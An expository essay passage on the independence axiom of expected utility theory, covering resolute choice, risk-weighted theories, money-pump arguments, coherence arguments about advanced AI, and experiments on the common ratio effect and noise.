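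If Bob does not get the job, an exploiter might offer to let them switch to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant thinks they should refuse. They chose Atlanta because Bob had a chance of getting the job, and they still regard that as a reason after he misses out. The same rule can favour a coin toss over either city. If Alice valued Atlanta at 9 and Boston at 1, and Bob the reverse, either city would give a product of 9, but a coin toss would give each of them an expected value of 5, and so a product of 25.

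In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Thornley summarises Gustafsson's reply to resolute choice as a dilemma. Resolute agents who carry out their plan may be acting against their current preferences, which seems irrational. Otherwise, they have changed their preferences to fit the plan and no longer have the ones they set out to defend. Ihor answers that an agent can escape the dilemma if its preferences were always about whole courses of events. At every point it prefers to continue with the best overall plan, so it never changes its mind or acts against its preferences.

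This answer works only if past chances affect how the agent ranks the remaining options. In the die game, the agent must prefer the coin toss to the million after having risked getting nothing, but prefer the million if offered the same choice on its own. Garrabrant's couple and Machina's mother can explain why the past matters by appealing to fairness. Someone who only dislikes the risk of getting nothing has a harder time explaining it, because that earlier risk is over once the die has landed on 3 or more.

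Ihor's main example is an agent who maximises the long-run growth rate of their wealth, an idea from a research programme called ergodicity economics. Suppose the agent bets on a fair coin, gaining 50 percent of the stake on heads and losing 40 percent on tails. Betting everything each time raises average wealth by 5 percent per round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run the agent almost certainly loses nearly everything. Betting a quarter of their wealth each time maximises its long-run growth rate.

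One critic objected that this example does not involve a violation of independence, because someone who maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth also bets a quarter, and they maximise expected utility. Ihor replied that the two agents differ when gains and losses are fixed sums, because the growth-rate agent is then risk-neutral. Another critic pointed out that expected-utility maximisers keep to their plans too. To illustrate resolute choice, Ihor would need an agent who keeps to a plan they would reject if they started again from that point, and the post doesn't include one.

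The same critic found a problem with Ihor's defence of Allais's preferences. Ihor argues that people can reasonably take more risks if the shared part of two gambles provides a safety net. But people with Allais's preferences do the opposite. They choose the safe option when the shared 89 percent chance pays $1 million and the risky one when it pays nothing.

### Caring about risk without violating dominance

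The philosopher Lara Buchak defends Allais's preferences in a different way. In her theory, people may give special weight to how likely they are to do at least as well as a certain level. For the outcomes w, m and b, with utilities 0, u and 1, the value of a lottery is

r(chance of m or b) × u + r(chance of b) × (1 − u),

where r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, this is expected utility. If r(x) = x², the person gives less weight to improvements that are unlikely. Suppose the utility of $1 million is 0.5 and that of $5 million is 1. Gamble 1 then has a value of 0.5 and Gamble 2 about 0.495, while Gamble 3 has a value of about 0.006 and Gamble 4 of 0.01. So the person has Allais's preferences.

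With two outcomes, the any-chance ranking is the extreme case where r is 1 for every chance above 0, and the any-risk ranking is the one where r is 0 for every chance below 1. But Buchak accepts stochastic dominance, as Gustafsson notes. In its strict form, dominance requires r to rise whenever the chance does, so it excludes both rankings. Because she accepts dominance, she also can't respond to the coin-toss argument against Allais's preferences by rejecting its dominance premise. She has to reject Prospect Guidance, Preferential Invulnerability or Continuity of Strict Preference.

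### Have we described the outcomes fully?

Defenders of independence can also deny that these people violate it. In Allais's example, someone who gets nothing from Gamble 2 might be very disappointed, because they could have had $1 million for certain. Thornley argues that getting nothing with this disappointment is a different outcome from getting nothing without it. If we distinguish the two, expected utility theory allows these people's preferences.

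*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that disappointment can't explain every case. Suppose the draw happens after the person's death and the money goes to their children, who never learn about the choice. The person might still want to avoid unnecessary risk. We could then include "took an avoidable risk" in the description of the outcome, just as we could with unfairness in the mother's choice.

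But this creates the same problem for the theorem as Armstrong's champion does. The axioms would require the mother to rank a lottery between giving Abbie the treat without a chance process and giving it to Ben without one, and no such lottery is possible. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concludes that either completeness or most of the other axioms become highly implausible, so we can no longer rely on the von Neumann–Morgenstern argument for maximising expected utility.

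Ihor also objects that independence becomes empty if we can always redescribe the outcomes, because no behaviour could then violate it. The textbook replies that many scientific theories have this feature and make predictions only together with further assumptions, some of which we can safely make, such as that players in a chess championship want to win. But this reply concerns using expected utility theory to describe behaviour. To criticise someone's preferences as irrational, we need to know which differences between outcomes they may care about.

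*Money-Pump Arguments* proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. Under this rule, if it is irrational for the academic to mind paying for a job they could have kept for free, they cannot escape the money pump by saying that they mind it. But the mother's concern with fairness does not seem irrational. The argument from exploitation therefore depends on judgements about what people may rationally care about, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

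### The dispute about advanced AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, has long argued that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid defeating their own purposes. On this view, we can predict that an advanced AI system will behave as if it had a utility function if it doesn't waste resources, even if we don't know how it works. Other researchers have made similar claims and appealed to "coherence theorems" to support them.

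Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents must satisfy the axioms to avoid exploitation or wasted resources. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes the axioms and doesn't mention exploitation or waste. Deriving the axioms from the avoidance of waste requires further premises, such as those in Gustafsson's arguments.

Chipman's investor supports Thornley's objection. The investor never chooses a plan that they consider worse than another and satisfies strict stochastic dominance, yet has no real-valued utility function. This exception is limited, because the investor does maximise expected utility on a lexicographic scale. Resolute agents with Allais's preferences are a larger exception, because they violate independence even though they too avoid paying for what they could have for free.

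An AI system might find it easier than a person to be resolute. In the die game, the sophisticated agent pays $100 because it can't otherwise stop itself from taking the million. If it could change its own program for free before the roll, it would commit itself to the coin toss that way instead. Garrabrant objects that arguments for expected utility assume that agents, after observing how something turned out, stop caring about what would have happened otherwise. He thinks that agents who are stable under reflection would still care, and would keep following the policy that seemed best before the observation.

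Gustafsson's dilemma applies here too, since the agent may have replaced its original preferences. But this matters less for predicting behaviour. An agent that commits itself to the coin toss has chosen according to a ranking that violates independence, and it acts on that choice whether or not we say its preferences have changed.

The argument for completeness is also disputed. Suppose someone finds neither a career as a cellist nor one as a surgeon better, even if the surgeon's salary is slightly higher. They might exchange the higher-paid surgeon's job for the cellist's job, and then the cellist's job for the lower-paid surgeon's job. Each exchange seems permissible, but they end up with a worse job than the one they started with. They can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already given up, so they would remain a cellist.

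The rule makes the last choice depend on the past, because someone who had never had the higher salary could accept the surgeon's job at the lower salary. *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that only the options still available should matter, and so excludes the rule. An AI developer who wants a system with incomplete preferences need not accept that assumption. The system would avoid the loss as long as it kept a record of what it had given up.

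Even where an exploitable sequence exists, an AI system may never face it. One of the claims quoted in Thornley's post includes the qualification that the situations in which an agent loses out "may not arise". Gustafsson holds that a single possible situation of this kind is enough to show that preferences are irrational. But a system has a practical reason to change its preferences only if it is likely to face such a situation.

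The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes suggested a different test in the discussion of *On The Independence Axiom*. He asked whether AI systems that satisfy independence would gain more resources over time than others in a competitive market. Another commenter replied that this depends on how we measure success. In the repeated bet, agents who stake everything have the highest average wealth, while those who stake a quarter of their wealth almost certainly end up richer. Both kinds of agent satisfy independence, with different utility functions, so the example gives no evidence about how agents who violate it would do.

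## Do actual choices survive mixing with a worst outcome?

Many people make choices that violate independence, whether or not they ought to satisfy it. Researchers usually test the axiom by asking people to choose between two lotteries, and then to choose again after both lotteries are mixed with the worst prize, which is often nothing.

### The common ratio effect

The best-known test appeared in *Prospect Theory* (1979), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked 95 people to imagine two choices:

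- 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, or an 80 percent chance of 4,000
- a 25 percent chance of 3,000, or a 20 percent chance of 4,000

In the first choice, 80 percent took the certain 3,000. In the second, 65 percent took the chance of 4,000, so at least 45 percent must have done both.

Let w be nothing, m be 3,000 and b be 4,000. Mixing both options in the first choice with a 75 percent chance of w produces the second choice. The certain 3,000 becomes a 25 percent chance of m, and the gamble becomes a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 percent chance of b. An expected-utility maximiser who strictly prefers one option in the first choice must therefore prefer its counterpart in the second. If w has utility 0 and b has utility 1, preferring the certain 3,000 requires m to have a utility above 0.8, while preferring the 20 percent chance of 4,000 requires a utility below 0.8.

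Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, because both chances of winning shrink in the same ratio. The reverse common ratio effect is the opposite switch, from the riskier option to the safer one. Because the researchers mix both options with the worst outcome, both patterns violate the condition Ozbek calls scale independence.

If people strictly prefer what they choose, they violate even weak independence. But a single choice doesn't show whether a preference is strict. On the any-risk ranking, 3,000 for certain is better than the gamble, and the two options in the second choice are equally bad, so someone with this ranking could pick either. Chipman's investor would choose the 3,000 in both choices, because it carries the smaller risk of getting nothing in each.

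The effect is common but far from universal. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) re-examined 143 experimental designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations. They found the common ratio effect in 59.4 percent of the designs, no effect in 30.1 percent and the reverse effect in 10.5 percent.

### A jump at certainty

Kahneman and Tversky explained the pattern with a certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to outcomes they are sure to get. The 3,000 loses this extra weight when we mix it with a chance of nothing.

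One way to model this is with a utility-of-gambling model, which gives each prize one utility when it is certain and another when it is part of a gamble. Suppose m, the 3,000 prize, has utility 0.75 in gambles, and the person adds 0.1 to the value of any prize that is certain. Then 3,000 for certain is worth 0.85, more than the gamble's 0.8. After mixing, neither option is certain, so the 3,000 option is worth 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19 and the gamble is worth 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the person switches to the gamble.

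The value of m falls from 0.85 to just under 0.75 when there is even a tiny chance of w. This jump violates the Archimedean axiom as well as independence. The person prefers m to an 80 percent chance of b, and prefers that gamble to w, so the Archimedean axiom requires some mixture of m and w to be better than the gamble. But no such mixture is worth more than 0.75. The person also violates stochastic dominance. A 90 percent chance of m with b otherwise can't turn out worse than m, but it is worth only 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.775. For someone who enjoys gambling, a prize is instead worth less when it is certain.

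However, the common ratio effect can also arise without a jump. In prospect theory, people multiply the utility of a prize by a weight that depends on its probability, and this weight can change smoothly. For a simulation in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) use a function that gives a probability of 0.8 a weight of about 0.68, 0.25 a weight of 0.29, and 0.2 a weight of 0.26. If we set the utility of 4,000 to 1, their utility function gives 3,000 a utility of 0.79. People with these weights and utilities prefer the certain 3,000 in the first choice (0.79 against 0.68) and the chance of 4,000 in the second (0.26 against 0.23).

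Researchers have to look at choices close to certainty to tell the two explanations apart. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) found that expected utility accurately described choices away from certainty but failed near it for about 40 percent of their participants. They rejected prospect theory's probability weights and considered the simplest explanation to be a direct preference for certainty, with separate utilities for certain and risky prizes.

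### Testing independence across the whole triangle

Most experiments on the common ratio effect cover only a small part of the probability triangle. Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, point out that about a third of the designs in the re-analysis used exactly Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities. Researchers also tend to offer a sure prize that most people will take. Only people who take it can show the common ratio effect, so few people in these designs can show the reverse effect.

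Jain and Nielsen therefore chose 45 lotteries spread evenly over the triangle for prizes of $10, $20 and $30. Participants chose between one of these lotteries and $20 for certain. They also made three versions of this choice in which both options were mixed with $10, the worst prize, with weights of 75, 50 and 25 percent on the original options. Each participant answered 17 such sets of four questions in random order. In some sets, a nearly certain option replaced the $20.

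The 118 participants in the main version, most of them undergraduates, violated independence in 25 percent of the comparisons with a certain $20. People who had first chosen the $20 switched to the riskier option in 15 percent of cases, while people who had first chosen the risky lottery switched to the safer option in 39 percent. So two thirds of the violations went in the opposite direction to the common ratio effect.

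Jain and Nielsen also tried three variations:

| Version | Participants | Violations after choosing the certain prize | Violations after choosing the risky lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed with $10 | 118 | 15% | 39% |
| Mixed with an equal chance of all three prizes | 147 | 14% | 37% |
| Prizes of $0, $10 and $20, online | 126 | 19% | 33% |
| Same as the first version, but online | 95 | 29% | 24% |

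The difference is reversed in the last row, which is the only direct repeat of the main version, so we should be cautious about the claim that people violate independence mostly after choosing the risky option. But these results make it hard to attribute most violations to a love of certainty.

The sets of four questions are a sharper test. If people depart from expected utility only because they prefer certainty, they should choose the $20 when it is certain and the riskier option in all three mixtures. Participants did this in only 29 of the 413 sets in which they violated independence. In another 72, they chose the risky lottery over the certain $20 but the safer option in all three mixtures, as someone who enjoys gambling might. A preference that changes only at certainty, in either direction, therefore fits only about a quarter of these sets. In the rest, participants switched between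 the safer and riskier options across the three mixtures, even though none of the mixtures offered certainty.

The nearly certain option gave $20 with probability 0.9, and $10 or $30 with probability 0.05 each. Its violation rate was 22 percent, compared with 25 percent for the certain $20, and again most violations came after people had chosen the riskier lottery. This is hard to explain on any account that gives certainty a special appeal.

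The result also counts against cautious expected utility, a theory that Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva designed to capture the certainty effect. Its main axiom allows mixing to reverse people's preference only when they prefer a certain prize to a lottery. Jain and Nielsen found that most reversals occurred when people preferred the lottery.

Jain and Nielsen's payment method makes their results harder to interpret. They picked one of each participant's 68 choices at random and paid only that one, so even the "certain" $20 had a 1-in-68 chance of being paid. The whole experiment was therefore a lottery over the participant's answers. Participants who reduced this lottery to final probabilities and violated independence might not have answered each question as if it were the only one. Jain and Nielsen assume that participants treated the questions separately, and therefore that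 they did not always reduce two-stage lotteries as the theorem requires.

### Could the reversals be noise?

People often answer the same question differently when they see it again. This inconsistency can produce a common ratio effect even in someone whose underlying preferences satisfy independence, because mixing with w makes the options more alike.

Suppose m has utility 0.84. The certain 3,000 then beats the gamble by 0.04, but after mixing the difference is a quarter of that, 0.01. Suppose also that a random error, equally likely to be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, is added to the difference each time the person chooses. The person will take the safer option 90 percent of the time before mixing, but only 60 percent after mixing. If the errors are independent, the person will show the common ratio effect in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 percent of cases and the reverse in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 percent.

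In this example, the person still chooses the safer option more often than not. But in a mixed group, noise can also reverse the majority. The online appendix to *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both choices, and one third prefer the riskier one. If those who prefer the safer option pick at random in the second choice, and nobody makes any other errors, the share choosing the safer option falls from two thirds to one third.

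Kahneman and Tversky's result is close to the limit of what noise of this kind can explain. If everyone chooses what they prefer at least half the time, and makes at least as many errors in the second choice as in the first, the share choosing the safer option can fall by half at most. It started at 80 percent, so it could fall no lower than 40 percent, but it fell to 35 percent. With 95 people, a gap of five points could easily be chance.

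To get around the problem, McGranaghan and colleagues asked 900 online participants for valuations. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, we could ask people what certain sum is as good as an 80 percent chance of 4,000, and what prize makes a 25 percent chance of winning it as good as a 20 percent chance of 4,000. Apart from noise, an expected-utility maximiser gives the same answer to both questions, while someone with a genuine common ratio preference gives a lower answer to the first. McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic difference in this direction, although individuals varied considerably. The same participants also made ordinary choices, which showed how noise could produce the common ratio effect in people without the underlying preference.

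Other valuations show the opposite pattern. In a study by Dean and Ortoleva (listed in the appendix), participants on average found $4 for certain as good as an 80 percent chance of $5.80. But they found a 25 percent chance of $4 as good as a 20 percent chance of only $5.27.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that average valuations can mislead unless people value each extra dollar equally, because expected-utility maximisers could give almost any pair of averages, depending on the noise. This is a serious problem for the method, but it doesn't easily explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found no effect. If each extra dollar matters less than the last and the noise takes its usual form, the bias makes a common ratio preference look more likely, as the appendix shows.

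Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter test for choices. A design shows the common ratio effect only if most participants choose the safer option before mixing and most choose the riskier one afterward. Of the 143 earlier designs, 41 percent show the effect and 7 percent show the reverse. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures are 10 percent.

The test treats a group as one person, so it would wrongly count the mixed group above as violating expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test that allows for such groups can almost never detect a violation. In 10,000 simulated experiments with a person who followed prospect theory, the more lenient test rejected expected utility 3 times and theirs rejected it 9,727 times.

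They also show why the choice of prizes and probabilities matters. Across 3,645 combinations, another person who follows prospect theory would show the common ratio effect in only 383, or 10.5 percent. In all 383, the certain prize was within 20 percent of the gamble's expected value. In most of the others, one option was so much better that mixing could not change the choice. Experiments with widely varying numbers may therefore miss a real effect, while experiments with carefully chosen numbers exaggerate how often it occurs.

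Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, address noise by repeating the questions. They gave 115 students in Zurich 18 pairs of lotteries, each 11 times, and measured how long the students took to answer. People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. The paper relies on a theorem that holds under a wide range of assumptions about noise. If someone has chosen p at least as often as q within every time limit, and more often within some, then that person must prefer p.

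The method identified a preference in almost 90 percent of cases. Many of these preferences showed the common ratio effect, for instance with 16 Swiss francs for certain against an 80 percent chance of 21. This is better evidence than single choices that some people's preferences violate independence. But the experiment included only three sets of prizes and probabilities for the common ratio effect, so we can't infer from it how widespread such preferences are across the triangle.

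In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) measured preferences over a wider range of prizes and probabilities. They report regular patterns that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility can explain and propose a new model based on a gamble's "upside potential".

### Why continuity is harder to test

In all these experiments the worst outcome was mild. In Jain and Nielsen's main version, participants who got the worst prize still went home with $10. Researchers can't ethically offer people a real gamble with death or ruin, and people's answers about hypothetical gambles may not show what they would do in real ones.

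A finite list of refusals also cannot prove that someone would refuse every risk of w, as Chipman's investor would. Someone who refuses a one-in-a-thousand chance of w to get b instead of m might still accept one in a million, or one in a billion. If they accept any such chance, then some risk of w is small enough for them, as the Archimedean axiom requires.

The same problem affects the evidence for a jump at certainty. If a prize loses much of its value when we add a 1 percent chance of w, its value may jump at certainty or fall steeply but continuously near it. Choices at a few probabilities can't distinguish these cases, and only a jump necessarily violates the Archimedean axiom.

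### Violations and norms

The fact that people violate independence doesn't show that it is rational to do so, just as mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. If everyone obeyed the axiom, that wouldn't support it as a norm either, since people might share a bad habit.

The cause of the violations still matters to the normative debate. If someone switches only because of noise, their underlying preferences satisfy independence, and they would probably accept that at least one of their choices was a slip. If they make the same pair of choices repeatedly, as in Zurich, defenders of the axiom have to explain what is wrong with the preferences themselves. It would then be more informative to show people the conflict and ask whether they want to change an answer. If they refused, we would still have to judge their reasons.

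The violations, whether or not they are rational, are a problem for anyone who wants to measure a person's utilities by matching outcomes with gambles, as in the proof of the theorem. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants would place the utility of 3,000 above 0.8 if we asked about the certain sum, and below 0.8 if we asked about a 25 percent chance of it.
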